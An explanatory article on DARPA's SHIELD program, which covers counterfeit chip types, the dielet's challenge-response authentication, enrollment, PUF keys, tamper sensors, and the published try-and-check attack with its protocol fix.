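# DARPA's SHIELD program: authentication dielets inside chip packages

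## What was SHIELD, and what problem was it meant to solve?

SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds new technology for the US military. The program aimed to develop an identity tag for computer chips, which DARPA called a dielet. The dielet was to be a far smaller chip, 100 micrometers on a side, that a manufacturer would seal inside the housing of an ordinary chip (the host chip) so that later buyers could check where the host chip came from.

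In its announcement of 24 February 2014, *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof*, DARPA asked for a dielet costing less than a penny, with a full encryption engine and sensors that register tampering. To check a part, a worker would hold a probe close to it. The probe would power the dielet by radio and pass its serial number to a remote server. The server would send back a number, and the dielet would return an encrypted answer that only the right secret key could produce. Because the dielet isn't wired to its host, the check would work on a loose, unpowered part.

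Kerry Bernstein managed the four-year, $50 million program, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics*. Northrop Grumman and the research institute SRI International did much of the work, and DARPA now lists the program as complete. It aimed to make counterfeiting too complex and slow to be profitable.

### From die to circuit board

A factory builds many copies of a chip's circuit at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A saw then cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. A bare die is brittle, and its contacts are too fine for a circuit board, so an assembly plant mounts it in a package, a plastic or ceramic housing with metal leads or balls of solder on the outside. The plant tests the finished part and prints the maker's name, the part number and a date code on top. The part then passes through one or more distributors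 to a firm that solders it onto a board.

Once a chip is packaged, a buyer looking at it sees only the package, and a counterfeiter can sand off the printed markings and replace them. Anyone can also remove chips from a discarded board by heating it until the solder melts, and many of those chips will still work.

### What counts as a fake

Many counterfeit chips contain genuine silicon. The US Commerce Department's definition, which the industry's trade body quotes in the *SIA Anti Counterfeiting Task Force Whitepaper* (2013), covers unauthorized copies, but also defective or used parts from the real maker that someone sells as new. The main types are these:

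- Recycled parts are used chips that someone has taken off old boards and sells as new.
- Remarked parts carry false print, such as a higher grade or a later date of manufacture. Many of them are recycled as well.
- Test rejects failed the maker's own tests, and someone diverted them from the scrap bin to the market.
- Overproduced parts come from the authorized factory, which made more than the design's owner ordered and sold the surplus on the side.
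- Cloned parts are another factory's copies, built from a stolen or reverse-engineered design and sometimes with altered functions.

*SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, a joint DARPA and SRI slide deck by Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, uses "counterfeit" only for parts that the original maker produced and treats clones separately. Most writers use "counterfeit" for all five.

The best data on how often each type of counterfeit turns up come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), a Commerce Department survey answered by 387 companies and military organizations and covering 2005 to 2008. Among microcircuits, the most common fake was a used part remarked as a higher grade. Nonworking parts and new parts falsely marked as a higher grade were also common. So few respondents reported overproduction that the bureau left it out of its charts.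 This is weak evidence that overproduction is rare, because a surplus chip can be physically identical to an authorized one and may never raise suspicion. Recycled and remarked parts also account for most incidents in the University of Florida's *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018).

Recycled chips are troublesome because they usually work, at least for a while. The C-130J transport aircraft flew with Samsung chips from the 1990s that a company in China had recycled and re-marked. DSIAC's *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain* reproduces Samsung's comment that nobody can predict the reliability of used parts. Serge Leef, who ran SHIELD after Bernstein, said in Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) that it is "really difficult" to tell recycled parts from new ones.

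### Why the Pentagon was exposed

A military aircraft or radar may serve for decades, while the commercial chips in it may stay in production for only a few years. Once production ends, brokers hold the remaining stock and the price rises. According to DARPA's slides for the SHIELD Proposers' Day, a March 2014 briefing for prospective contractors, a part that sells for $10 to $50 in production can cost $8,000 once it is obsolete. At that price, even a single chip can be worth some effort to counterfeit.

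However, 57 percent of counterfeit incidents in 2008 involved parts that were still in production, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Most counterfeits were also inexpensive, according to the same DARPA slides, with more than 60 percent selling for $10 or less. The bureau found most incidents among parts with a resale value between $1.01 and $100, which is consistent with DARPA's figure but too wide a range to confirm it. Weapon systems contain many cheap parts, and the failure of one can stop the whole system from working. Dealing with fake memory chips in the mission computers of the THAAD missile defense system cost $2.7 million, according to DSIAC.

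A long supply chain makes the problem worse because parts can be swapped at each transfer, and one dishonest broker undermines everyone else's careful paperwork. DARPA's slides described a Joint Strike Fighter component that changed hands 15 times before final installation. In *Our Annapurna*, Bernstein (2017) used the same example, credited it to analyses by IDC Manufacturing Insights and Booz Allen, and concluded that chain of custody had become unworkable. Of the organizations in the Commerce survey that had encountered counterfeits, 64 percent named brokers as a source and 46 percent named independent distributors.

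The Pentagon's own practices added to the problem. Many of its purchasing offices told the Bureau of Industry and Security that procurement rules pushed them toward unauthorized or independent sellers. Only 26 percent of the organizations in the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores military spares, did any testing before stocking parts. Eighty-two percent of the organizations said they had difficulty identifying counterfeits, and those that had no difficulty owned or could use equipment such as X-ray machines.

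The size of the problem is much less certain. The bureau counted 3,868 incidents in 2005 and an estimated 9,356 in 2008, but one incident could involve one part or a thousand, and some of the rise may reflect better detection. A Senate inquiry covering 2009 and 2010 found 1,800 suspected cases involving more than a million parts, and traced 70 percent of the parts to China, as Nextgov reported in *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012). DARPA's 2014 announcement applied the million figure to "the past two years", although the inquiry's period had ended more than three years earlier. Scientific American cited a military estimate that up to 15 percent of spare and replacement parts were counterfeit. Because the bureau found so little testing and record-keeping, this estimate is better read as a guess.

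### What TRUST and IRIS left uncovered

DARPA had already funded two programs on suspect chips. TRUST (Trusted Integrated Circuits) began with contracts in late 2007, and IRIS (Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits) succeeded it, according to Defense Industry Daily. Both dealt mainly with problems that might arise in a chip before it was sold.

TRUST developed methods for detecting malicious changes to chips when the military had to rely on design or manufacturing it did not control. *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008), by Dean Collins of DARPA, describes how engineers would check a chip from an untrusted foundry (a factory that builds other firms' designs). They would strip one finished device layer by layer, image the layers, work out the circuit and compare it with the design file sent to the factory. DARPA scored the methods on how likely they were to detect a change and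 how likely they were to wrongly reject a good chip, and it tightened both standards from year to year, according to its *TRUST* page. IRIS covered cases where the buyer had only limited specifications to compare against. Its researchers were to work out a chip's function without destroying the chip and estimate reliability from a small number of samples, according to DARPA's *IRIS* page.

These methods suit a batch that comes straight from a factory. If a hundred chips share the same masks and history, taking one apart gives good evidence about the other ninety-nine. In a tray from a broker, ninety-nine chips may be genuine while the hundredth has spent eight years in a server that was later discarded. Comparing the old chip with the design would not catch it, because its circuit still matches. Collins did list one TRUST challenge that came close to SHIELD's purpose, which was to identify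 an individual FPGA, a type of chip that the customer configures after purchase. But this was one item in a program about design and fabrication, and it did not cover the cheap parts that make up so much of the counterfeit trade.

Bernstein's 2017 slides sorted attacks on a chip by stage, from design to use, and placed TRUST and IRIS at the manufacturer and SHIELD in distribution. He also argued for guarding the later stages by comparing the effort involved. Designing a high-performance processor takes about 1,000 person-years, while one recent supply-chain attack had taken less than 1.2. The comparison is loose, since corrupting a design takes less work than producing it. Still, a recycler needs a heat source and a printer, and it is hard to think of an attack on a design that needs so little.

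SHIELD therefore assumes that a part is sound when it leaves its original maker. The dielet is evidence of the host chip's origin, but it does not examine the host's circuit. If a foundry added a malicious function to a chip, the chip would still ship with a genuine dielet and pass every SHIELD check.

This assumption is hard to reconcile with DARPA's stated goal. The 2014 announcement, made before anyone had built the device, spoke of "100 percent assurance" against threats including recycled parts, false markings, clones, covertly repackaged parts, overproduction and test rejects. The last two can begin at the factory or the assembly plant. A dielet can stop them only if someone honest controls enrollment, the step that records a dielet's identity and key on the server and links them to a particular host chip. If a plant makes a thousand extra chips, it must not have valid dielets for them,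 and if a chip fails testing after it has received a dielet, its record must be removed from the server. SHIELD therefore needs a trustworthy party at the point of origin, even when the factory itself is under suspicion.

### The target specification

*Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (DARPA, 2015) quotes Bernstein as saying that the system was meant for "an untrained operator at any place along the supply chain", who would get an answer on the spot and "essentially for free". Most of the specification follows from the needs of that user and from the low price of the parts.

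| Property | DARPA's target |
|---|---|
| Area | 0.01 square millimeters (100 by 100 micrometers) |
| Transistors | about 100,000 |
| Power | about 50 microwatts |
| Secret key | 256 bits |
| Serial number | 64 bits |
| Time for one check | about 2 seconds |
| Position | about 1 millimeter below the package surface |
| Cost | under one cent |

Cost is the most important requirement for the tag. If most counterfeits sell for $10 or less, a one-dollar tag would protect only the more expensive parts, which are counterfeited least. A one-cent tag would add 0.1% to the cost of a $10 part and 1% to that of a $1 part, though what DARPA's one-cent figure was meant to cover is a separate question.

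The dielet is small to keep its cost down. Factories process silicon by the wafer, so each dielet costs less when more of them fit on one. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about seven million squares of 0.01 square millimeters, ignoring the area lost to sawing. The small size also lets the dielet fit into packages that were not designed for it, and is meant to make it so fragile that a thief who tries to pull it out will break it. But the cipher, memory, radio and tamper sensors must all fit in that square, so the design allows for about 100,000 transistors, or ten million per square millimeter.

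The dielet's power is limited because DARPA wanted no change to the host chip's design or reliability, which ruled out drawing current from the host. A battery would not fit or last. All the energy therefore has to arrive by radio during the check, through an antenna small enough for a dielet. The advantage is that a clerk can test a part straight from the tray, without a circuit board and without knowing what the part does.

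Conventional inspection depends on judgments about surface texture, print quality or X-ray images, which an untrained operator cannot be expected to make. SHIELD replaces them with a pass or fail result based on a secret key. The key has 256 bits, so there are about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to find the right one by trial. The server uses a serial number to look up each chip's key. Its 64 bits allow about 18 billion billion values, enough for every chip the industry could make to have its own.

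People will check parts only if checking is fast. At two seconds per part, a worker with a handheld reader needs a little over half an hour to check a thousand parts, not counting handling time. That is tolerable at a receiving dock, and DARPA also expected automated probes to be used for larger volumes.

Placing the dielet a millimeter deep prevents a counterfeiter from simply peeling it off and sticking it on something else. The depth also makes radio communication harder, because the reader has to power the chip and receive its signal when it lies ten times as far below the surface as it is wide. Scientific American later described a probe that had to come within half a millimeter of the dielet, half the distance in the original target.

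## How does a dielet prove its identity?

A check starts when a worker holds the reader, a probe connected to a phone or tablet, about a millimeter from the dielet. The dielet has to prove that it holds a certain secret key without sending the key itself, because anyone who intercepted the key could copy it into a fake. Engineers call this kind of exchange challenge-response. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *DTR-SHIELD*, describe DARPA's version of the exchange, which runs as follows:

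1. The reader's radio field powers the dielet, and the dielet sends its 64-bit serial number. The phone forwards the number to the verification server.
2. The server looks up the serial number in its database. If it finds a match, it generates a random 128-bit number, the challenge, and sends it to the dielet through the phone and reader.
3. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its secret key, using the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the US government's standard cipher.
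4. With the same key, the dielet encrypts a few bits that record the state of its tamper sensors. It sends back both results, which are 128 bits each.
5. The server has its own copy of the key. It decrypts the first result and compares it with the challenge, then decrypts the second and reads the sensor report.
6. If the challenge matches and the sensors have recorded no tampering, the server sends a pass to the phone.

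DARPA specified in 2014 that the challenge would travel unencrypted, which does little harm. An eavesdropper can record a challenge and its answer, but nobody knows a practical way to work out an AES key from such pairs. The recording won't help in a later check either, because there are about 3 × 10^38 possible challenges and the server is very unlikely to send the same one twice. If the dielet always gave the same reply, like a password, a counterfeiter could record it once and program it into any number of cheap tags.

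Encrypting the sensor report hides it from eavesdroppers, but the same report always encrypts to the same result. Jin and van Dijk found a way for counterfeiters to exploit this (*Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD*).

The phone only relays messages and never holds a key, so stealing a reader doesn't help anyone make a fake dielet. But the worker sees the result only on the phone's screen, and a phone with malicious software could display a pass for any part. Lee and colleagues therefore require that the user be able to trust the phone, and suggest running the checking software in a protected area of its processor. They also assume a secure connection between phone and server.

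A pass means that a dielet with the right key was in front of the reader and that its sensors reported no tampering. The buyer has to get any other information, including what the host chip is supposed to be, from the server's records.

### Enrollment

The server can check only the dielets it has on record. Enrollment creates each record in two stages, the first for the dielet alone and the second for the dielet and its host chip together.

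The first stage takes place at wafer test, when the dielets are still part of the wafer and a machine touches fine needles to their contacts. SRI wrote a 256-bit key and a 64-bit serial number into each dielet's nonvolatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. Kane, Braun and colleagues report in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics* that SRI also enrolled the dielet with the server at this stage. The key never leaves the dielet during a check, but a second copy has existed since wafer test. Anyone who could copy keys at the test machine could build fakes that the server would accept.

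Serge Leef described a variant in *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, an article from the military electronics association AFCEA. In this variant, the factory queries each new dielet for an identity that comes from random variation in its silicon, a step Leef compared to issuing a birth certificate.

Between the two stages, the dielets usually travel from the factory that made them to the plant that will insert them. Jin and van Dijk consider this trip the main threat to enrollment and proposed a protocol to protect it. A strong radio antenna switches on all the dielets on a wafer at once, and each generates its own random key and serial number and sets a counter to one. The factory uploads these values to the server as the dielets leave the wafer. After a trusted assembly plant has inserted a dielet, it runs a one-time initial check that turns on the tamper sensors, confirms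 the database entry and moves the counter to two. A dielet that disappears on the way never completes this check, so the server can refuse it. Because the dielets generate their own serial numbers, two could in principle have the same one, but this is extremely unlikely with 128-bit numbers.

The second stage links the dielet to its host through a database entry. Leef described it as another interaction with the server that verifies "that this particular dielet was bound to ...". No wire connects the two chips, so the dielet cannot identify its host and would answer a challenge just as correctly inside another chip's package. The accuracy of the database entry therefore depends entirely on the physical attachment and the tamper sensors.

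If a counterfeiter re-marks a commercial-grade chip as military-grade, the cryptographic check will still succeed because the dielet inside is untouched. The buyer can detect the fraud only if the server's record includes the chip's original grade and date code, and someone compares them with the print on the package.

Under SRI's plan for a commercial service, described in slides by Bernstein and colleagues, one organization would control the dielets and install them. A chip maker would ship its packaged parts to a "SHIELD facility", which would install the dielets and send the parts back or on to a distributor. This would reduce the risk of losing dielets in transit, but the host chips would have to make an extra trip. If someone swapped used chips into a shipment before it reached the facility, the facility would install genuine dielets in them, and the used chips would pass every later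 check.

### Why the server and the dielet share a key

AES is a shared-key cipher, so the dielet and the server need the same secret key. The main alternative is public-key cryptography, in which the dielet would sign the challenge with a private key and anyone could verify the signature with the matching public key. The server would then hold no secrets that could be used to forge a dielet, and a reader with a stored list of public keys could check parts offline.

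DARPA wanted "NSA-level encryption", according to its program summary, *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*. Public-key methods can also meet a high standard of security, but they were probably too large for the dielet. Ibrahim, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *THzID*, built a wireless tag with a compact public-key engine of about 25,000 gates. At the usual four transistors per gate, that engine alone would have used up the dielet's budget of about 100,000 transistors, leaving none for the memory, radio or sensors.

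AES takes much less computation than public-key cryptography. To encrypt with a 256-bit key, it puts a 16-byte block through 14 rounds of substitution and mixing. A circuit that handles one byte per clock cycle needs 14 × 16 = 224 cycles, which matches the figure Lee and colleagues report for a compact AES core. The main operation in the public-key tag took about 650,000 cycles. Even so, the AES core filled 55 percent of a dielet's area in an older 32-nanometer process.

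Energy looks like less of an obstacle than area. The public-key engine used 14.4 microjoules per operation, which a 50-microwatt supply can deliver in about 0.3 seconds. That would fit within a two-second check, although a dielet would also have to power its other circuits. The whole tag measured 1.6 square millimeters, 160 times the area of a dielet, but public-key cryptography accounts for only part of that area because the tag also carried four antennas and an array of light cells for power.

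Using a shared key makes the server a serious weak point. A thief who copied the server's keys could build a working imitation of every enrolled dielet, and the server could not tell the imitations from the originals by their answers. Nobody could then issue new keys to dielets already sealed inside chips, because a key in one-time programmable memory cannot be changed once it is written. SRI kept its keys in Amazon's Key Management Service, a commercial system for guarding encryption keys.

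It also means that no one can complete a check without the server. A worker on a ship with no connection, or in a secure building that bars phones, can read a dielet's serial number but can't tell whether the dielet is genuine. The server, which DARPA expected industry to own, has to keep running for as long as the parts are in use, which may be decades. If the owner closed down and lost the keys, the dielets that depended on them could no longer be authenticated.

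Public keys would have solved only part of this problem. An offline reader could use them to confirm that a dielet was genuine, but it would still need to contact a server from time to time to learn whether a maker had reported a shipment stolen or withdrawn a part that failed its tests. A central server can also detect when the same serial number appears in two distant places within an hour, which separate offline readers cannot do.

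### Two designs for the same check

SRI and Northrop Grumman both built systems around this kind of exchange, but they made different choices about the radio and the key.

| | SRI | Northrop Grumman |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna | Two, on the dielet | One coil on the dielet, at 5.8 gigahertz |
| Secret key | 256 bits in nonvolatile memory | 256 bits, from a PUF and one-time programmable memory |
| Reader | Probe controlled by an Android phone or tablet | Near-field probe from NoiseFigure Research |
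| Server | Amazon Web Services, over an encrypted connection | Central database, with software from RFID Global Solution |

RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016), which describes the project at an early stage, is the source for the Northrop Grumman suppliers in the table. *5.8 GHz Near Field Power Harvesting Circuitry Implemented in 14 nm CMOS* (Suko, Ralston and colleagues, 2019) reports that Northrop Grumman's finished design also included a random number generator. In DARPA's version of the exchange, only the server needs random numbers, so the company may have used a modified protocol.

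Ordinary radio tags, such as those in shop labels, have a small chip attached to a much larger antenna. A dielet must fit its antenna within its own 0.1 millimeters, and a coil of that size catches very little of the reader's magnetic field. Raising the frequency helps, because a faster-changing field induces a higher voltage in the coil. Northrop Grumman's dielet uses 5.8 gigahertz, more than 400 times the frequency that contactless bank cards use.

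The same coil carries power and data. A reader can send data by varying the strength of its field in a pattern that the dielet detects. The dielet needs no transmitter to reply. It switches the electrical load on its own coil, which causes a small disturbance in the shared field that the reader picks up. Engineers call this load modulation, and Suko and colleagues list it among the functions of Northrop Grumman's dielet.

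Most of the reader's power is lost before it reaches the dielet. *RF and Acoustic methods for Power & Communication*, by Gong, Gao and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Carnegie Mellon University, describes a three-coil link for SHIELD that delivered about 0.2 percent of the power across a gap of half a millimeter. At that efficiency, a reader has to transmit about 25 milliwatts to supply a dielet with 50 microwatts, before further losses inside the dielet. A handheld device can easily transmit that much. Moving the coils 0.6 millimeters out of line cut the received power to a quarter, which would raise the requirement to about 100 milliwatts.

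A worker therefore has to aim the probe to within a fraction of a millimeter at a tiny chip that isn't visible through the package. Northrop Grumman planned to put the dielet at a marked position, according to RFID Journal. Gong and colleagues were also designing an extender to reach a dielet from 10 centimeters away, with an efficiency of about 0.006 percent. The reader would then need about 0.8 watts, again before losses in the dielet. For metal packages, which they noted are unsuitable for radio, they developed an ultrasound sensor and tested it under plastic covers of various thicknesses.

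### What a PUF adds to a stored key

SRI's dielet stores its whole key in memory, where it remains even when the power is off. A laboratory with enough skill and equipment might therefore be able to open the dielet and read the key. Northrop Grumman made this harder by combining a key in one-time programmable memory with one from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a value from random manufacturing variation. Suko and colleagues call the result a "split 256 bit key".

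A PUF works because no two transistors are exactly alike, even when their designs are identical. One type compares many pairs of matched components and turns each comparison into a 0 or a 1. The pattern differs from chip to chip but stays roughly the same each time a given chip produces it. Because the pattern appears only when the circuit has power, someone who reads the memory of an unpowered dielet gets only part of the key. If the PUF supplied half of the 256 bits, that person would still face 2^128 possibilities for the rest, far too many to try.

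A cipher needs exactly the same key every time. If even one bit is wrong, the encrypted answer comes out completely different and a genuine part fails the check. If each bit of a 256-bit PUF key had a 1 percent chance of flipping, all 256 bits would be right only about 8 percent of the time. Designers therefore add error correction, which takes up some of the dielet's scarce area. Lee and colleagues also warn that a PUF can become less reliable over time, which matters for a tag that may sit in a warehouse for 20 years before anyone checks it. The part of the key in one-time programmable memory doesn't depend on the PUF's stability, but the dielet needs both parts of the key to answer correctly.

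A PUF also does not remove the main weakness of a shared key. The server needs the complete key to check an answer, so the factory has to read out the PUF's contribution at enrollment and store it. A thief who breaks into the server gets the same information whether the key came from a PUF or a memory cell.

A PUF identifies the dielet but does not bind it to its host. Leef likened the PUF's signature to a person's fingerprints, iris scan and voice put together, and called it "essentially guaranteed to be unique". The signature comes from the dielet's own silicon, so if someone managed to move the dielet intact to another package, the PUF would still produce the same key.

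### Where the time goes

Kane and colleagues report that a complete check with SRI's system took one to two seconds, including internet delays. The dielet and its radio link probably account for little of that time.

DARPA's exchange sends 448 bits between the dielet and the phone: 64 for the serial number, 128 for the challenge and 256 for the two encrypted results. Northrop Grumman's link carried 6,250 bits per second from the reader to the dielet. At that rate, the challenge, the only part sent to the dielet, would take 0.02 seconds. If the replies traveled at the same rate, sending all 448 bits would take about 0.07 seconds. The two AES encryptions need 448 clock cycles in a compact core, which would take less than 0.005 seconds even with a slow clock of 100,000 cycles per second.

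This estimate combines one company's data rate with the other's total time. But SRI's link would have had to run at less than about 900 bits per second, one-seventh of Northrop Grumman's rate, for the radio to take half of a one-second check. Most of the one to two seconds must therefore have gone to the network and to processing on the phone and server. In DARPA's exchange, the phone has to contact the server twice, first for a challenge and then for a result.

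A faster dielet would therefore save very little time. Removing one of the two trips to the server would save more, and Jin and van Dijk's revised protocol does this by letting the phone choose the challenge. A receiving dock could also run several probes at once, because the waits would overlap. With ten probes, a thousand checks would take a little over three minutes instead of more than half an hour.

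## Can a counterfeiter move or fake a dielet?

No wire joins the dielet to its host chip, so a correct answer to a challenge is evidence about the host only if nobody has separated the two since enrollment. The assurance that they still belong together is called binding.

A counterfeiter could take a dielet out of a genuine chip, perhaps a dead one from a scrap dealer, and put it into a clone. The genuine chip has to be the type of part the clone imitates, because the server records which type of part the dielet belongs in. It may be easier to leave the dielet in place and change the chip around it. Slides by Bernstein and colleagues show that SRI demonstrated its dielet in a Kyocera package with a small well for it. If a package of that kind has a removable lid, someone could lift the lid, swap the main die and glue the lid back.

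DARPA planned to make the dielet so fragile that it would break on removal, and to give it unpowered sensors that light, X-rays or heat would permanently alter. DARPA's program summary lists imaging, desoldering and opening the package among the events the sensors should capture.

### Making the dielet break

Draper, an engineering laboratory in Massachusetts, worked on making the dielet fragile. After an ordinary factory has finished the circuit on the front of the silicon, Draper's engineers etch a pattern of trenches into the back. Freifeld and Chaparala report in *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies* that the trenches on a test wafer 10 micrometers thick were 7 micrometers deep, leaving parts of the circuit with only 3 micrometers of silicon. The dielet should crack if someone tries to pry it loose. If it only bends, the strain should change its electrical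 behavior enough to stop it from working.

The dielet must survive a machine picking it up, placing it in a package and sealing it in, but still break under a thief's tools. Silicon dies vary in strength, which narrows the margin between the load a dielet must survive and the load that must break it. Draper therefore used computer models of stress to design patterns that would break at a more predictable load. It made and tested many versions to check the models, and some patterns made the die stronger.

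Freifeld and Chaparala give no figure for how often a dielet survived an attempt to remove it. A skilled thief might use hot acid instead of prying. Failure-analysis laboratories routinely open plastic packages this way, because the acid dissolves the plastic and puts little mechanical stress on the silicon. A thief could also cut out a small block of the package containing the dielet and set the block into a fake. A block one millimeter across would leave almost half a millimeter of plastic on every side of the dielet, enough to protect it from the tools and the light. The patch would be visible, but counterfeiters already resurface packages to hide old markings and could try to hide the patch the same way.

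SRI's dielet was 30 micrometers thick, three times as thick as Draper's test wafer, and neither SRI's slides nor the poster by Kane and colleagues mentions a fragility pattern. The slides also describe a simpler way to install a dielet, by gluing it to the surface of a finished chip with epoxy. This would suit the old stock that brokers sell, and DARPA had asked in 2014 for dielets that could go onto existing trusted parts. But a thief would not have to cut through the package to reach a dielet glued to its surface.

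To bind the tag to the chip more strongly, Bernstein and colleagues suggested building the dielet's circuit into an unused area of the host's own die, where nobody could remove it without destroying the host. This requires changing the host's design, which DARPA had wanted to avoid, and it can't be done to chips that already exist.

Another approach uses the joint between the tag and the object as the identifier. *A Packageless Anti Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub THz Wave Scattering* (2024), from a group at MIT, describes a tag attached with glue that contains metal particles. The tag sends a very high-frequency radio wave through its own silicon into the glue, and the particles scatter the wave in a pattern unique to that joint. Peeling the tag off and gluing it to another object produces a different pattern. The design would have to shrink a great deal to do SHIELD's job, because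 the tag measures 4.2 square millimeters, 420 times the area of a dielet, and the particles are about 300 micrometers across, three times the width of a dielet.

### What the sensors record

A dielet has power only during a check, and an attack can happen at any other time, so its sensors have to work without power. Draper's sensor is a floating gate, a small conductor surrounded by insulation, much like a cell in flash memory. Engineers charge the gate at a trusted site, then remove access to the programming circuit so that nobody can recharge the gate later. Heat and X-rays drain some of the charge, and the voltage remaining at the next check indicates how much exposure the dielet has had. The loss levels off below a certain energy, which should keep the sensor from discharging in ordinary storage.

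In Draper's oven tests, the voltage fell each time the sensor went through a soldering cycle, which kept it above 200°C for about 90 seconds. In its X-ray tests, a dose of 700 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) shifted the voltage by about as much as one soldering cycle. A thief might use a detailed three-dimensional X-ray scan to locate the dielet or study the host. Such a scan typically delivers about 20,000 rad, nearly 30 times the tested dose, and should be easy to detect.

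Heat and X-rays leave the same kind of mark on the sensor. Careful buyers X-ray suspicious parts, and a long enough exposure could make a new part look as if someone had already soldered it. A metal lid can keep the sensor from registering X-rays at all. Freifeld and Chaparala note that 0.25 millimeters of Kovar, an alloy used in package lids, would completely block their test X-rays, although X-rays that weak would not give the thief a picture either.

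Draper reported tests of heat and X-rays, and said the same technology could be adapted to detect light and chemicals. In early 2019, when DARPA was testing two prototypes, Route Fifty reported that dielets could supply data on light exposure as well as temperature. A light sensor would detect someone opening a package on an ordinary workbench, but not in the dark.

### One heating or two?

Heat is the most important signal because recycled parts are so common and a recycler has no reason to touch the dielet. A used chip still contains its genuine dielet, which will respond correctly to every challenge even though the chip isn't new.

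But honest manufacturers heat chips too. Soldering a part to a board requires reflow, which heats the whole board enough to melt the solder, and removing the part usually requires the same. A sensor that records only whether a chip has ever been that hot cannot distinguish a new part on a new board from a used part on a new board, but one that counts heating cycles can do better. The table shows how many cycles to expect after packaging, assuming that every step reaches full reflow temperature.

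| History of the part | Heating cycles |
|---|---|
| New and never mounted | 0 |
| Mounted on a board with parts on one side | 1 |
| Mounted on a board with parts on both sides | 1 or 2 |
| Mounted once, then removed | 2 or 3 |
| Removed and given new solder balls for resale | 3 or 4 |
| Recycled and mounted on another board | 3 to 6 |

Parts arrive loose at a receiving dock, so any reading above zero there means that someone has heated the part since it left the factory. On a finished board, a reading of one or two cycles is normal. To interpret the reading, the server therefore needs information about whether the part is loose or mounted.

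The server also needs a starting value. Draper planned to program the sensor before packaging, but some packaging steps, such as attaching solder balls, reach reflow temperature. The plant would therefore have to take a reading after the last hot step and store it as the starting value. Draper's sequence includes a screening step at about that point.

At each later handover, the record should contain the new sensor reading, whether the part was loose or mounted, and any legitimate heating since the previous entry, such as a repair. If the count rises by two between one broker and the next with no recorded reason, the second broker has a used part. If firms don't record their repairs, legitimately repaired parts will fail the check. If anyone can add an entry, a recycler can invent a repair to explain the extra heat.

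Good records could make the heat sensor unnecessary in many cases. If the board's manufacturer scanned every chip before soldering it, the server could mark the chip as installed, and a loose chip with the same serial number would fail its next check. The sensor is most useful when the manufacturer didn't scan the chips.

Northrop Grumman's dielet was to include a temperature sensor for this purpose. RFID Journal reported in 2016 that Sandia, a US government laboratory, was developing a thin film whose electrical resistance would change at 220°C or more, and that a reading might show how many times this had happened. Such a count would resolve most of the cases in the table. If the film can change only once, it can still separate new loose parts from used ones, but it is no longer useful after someone mounts the part.

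A recycler could also remove chips at a temperature below the sensor's threshold. Common lead-free solder melts at about 217°C, but the tin-lead solder in much older equipment melts at 183°C, so a careful recycler could strip an old board at 200°C without tripping a sensor set to 220°C. Repair technicians also use bismuth alloys that mix with old solder and keep it liquid at much lower temperatures, which might get past Draper's sensor as well. Someone dealing in obsolete parts at $8,000 each might take this trouble, though someone who strips boards over an open fire probably wouldn't.

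### The try-and-check attack

No sensor will catch every removal. Lee and colleagues use ρ for the probability that the sensors register a removal, so a moved dielet has a 1 − ρ chance of looking untouched. Suppose ρ is 90 percent and a thief moves 1,000 dielets into fake chips. If all of them survive the move, about 100 will pass a check and 900 will fail. A thief who can tell which ones will pass will sell only those and throw away the rest. Otherwise, the thief has to sell them all, and nine out of ten will raise an alarm.

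DARPA's example protocol, published with its call for proposals, allowed the thief to do exactly that. Jin and van Dijk call this the try-and-check attack. They write the dielet's answer as R = Enc(C) | Enc(S), meaning the encrypted challenge followed by the encrypted sensor status. The attack has three steps:

1. The thief sends a challenge to a genuine chip with an ordinary reader and stores the answer.
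2. The thief moves the dielet into a fake chip, which may or may not trip a sensor.
3. The thief sends the same challenge again. If the answer is the same as before, no sensor has tripped and the fake will pass.

A thief can detect a change in the sensor status without being able to read the sensor report. AES always turns the same input into the same output under a given key, so if the thief repeats a challenge and the response differs, the sensor status has changed. The thief can send these challenges because the dielet responds to any reader that powers it and cannot verify that a challenge came from the real server.

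The thief could get the same information by running an ordinary check and reading the result on the phone, but the server would record every failure. In try-and-check, the thief never contacts the server, so the attack leaves no trace there, as van Dijk, Haider and colleagues (2017) explain in the lecture slides *RSA Background and Timing Attack*.

According to the abstract of the paper by Jin and van Dijk, the attack "nullifies the effectiveness of SHIELD's main goal", which was to detect and trace tampering with significant probability. How much this would help a counterfeiter depends on the price of the part. If each attempt costs c for the donor chip and labor, and the sensors catch a fraction ρ of removals, each fake that passes costs c / (1 − ρ) on average. With c at $20, each passing fake costs $200 if the sensors catch 90 percent of removals and $2,000 if they catch 99 percent. At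 either cost, faking an $8,000 part would be profitable but faking a $10 part would not. These costs are illustrative, and none of the published work on SHIELD's sensors cited here gives a measured value for ρ.

### The repair and its price

Jin and van Dijk proposed changing the answer to R = Enc(C|Counter) XOR S. The dielet keeps a counter that goes up by one with every answer. It joins the counter to the challenge, C, and encrypts the two together, so the result is different each time, even if the thief repeats the challenge. It then XORs the result with the sensor status, S, which flips each bit of the result where S has a 1. To someone without the key, an answer with a tripped sensor looks as random as one without.

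In the protocol Lee and colleagues describe, the phone picks a random 50-bit challenge. The dielet encrypts it together with an 8-bit counter, keeps the first 50 bits of the result, and XORs them with the sensor bits followed by a row of zeros. The server, which has its own copy of the key and counter, repeats the encryption and undoes the XOR. If the zeros are in the right place, the dielet must have the key, and the bits before the zeros are the sensor report. The server tries up to eight counter values in case earlier answers got lost. A fake that sent random bits would pass about once in 140 trillion attempts.

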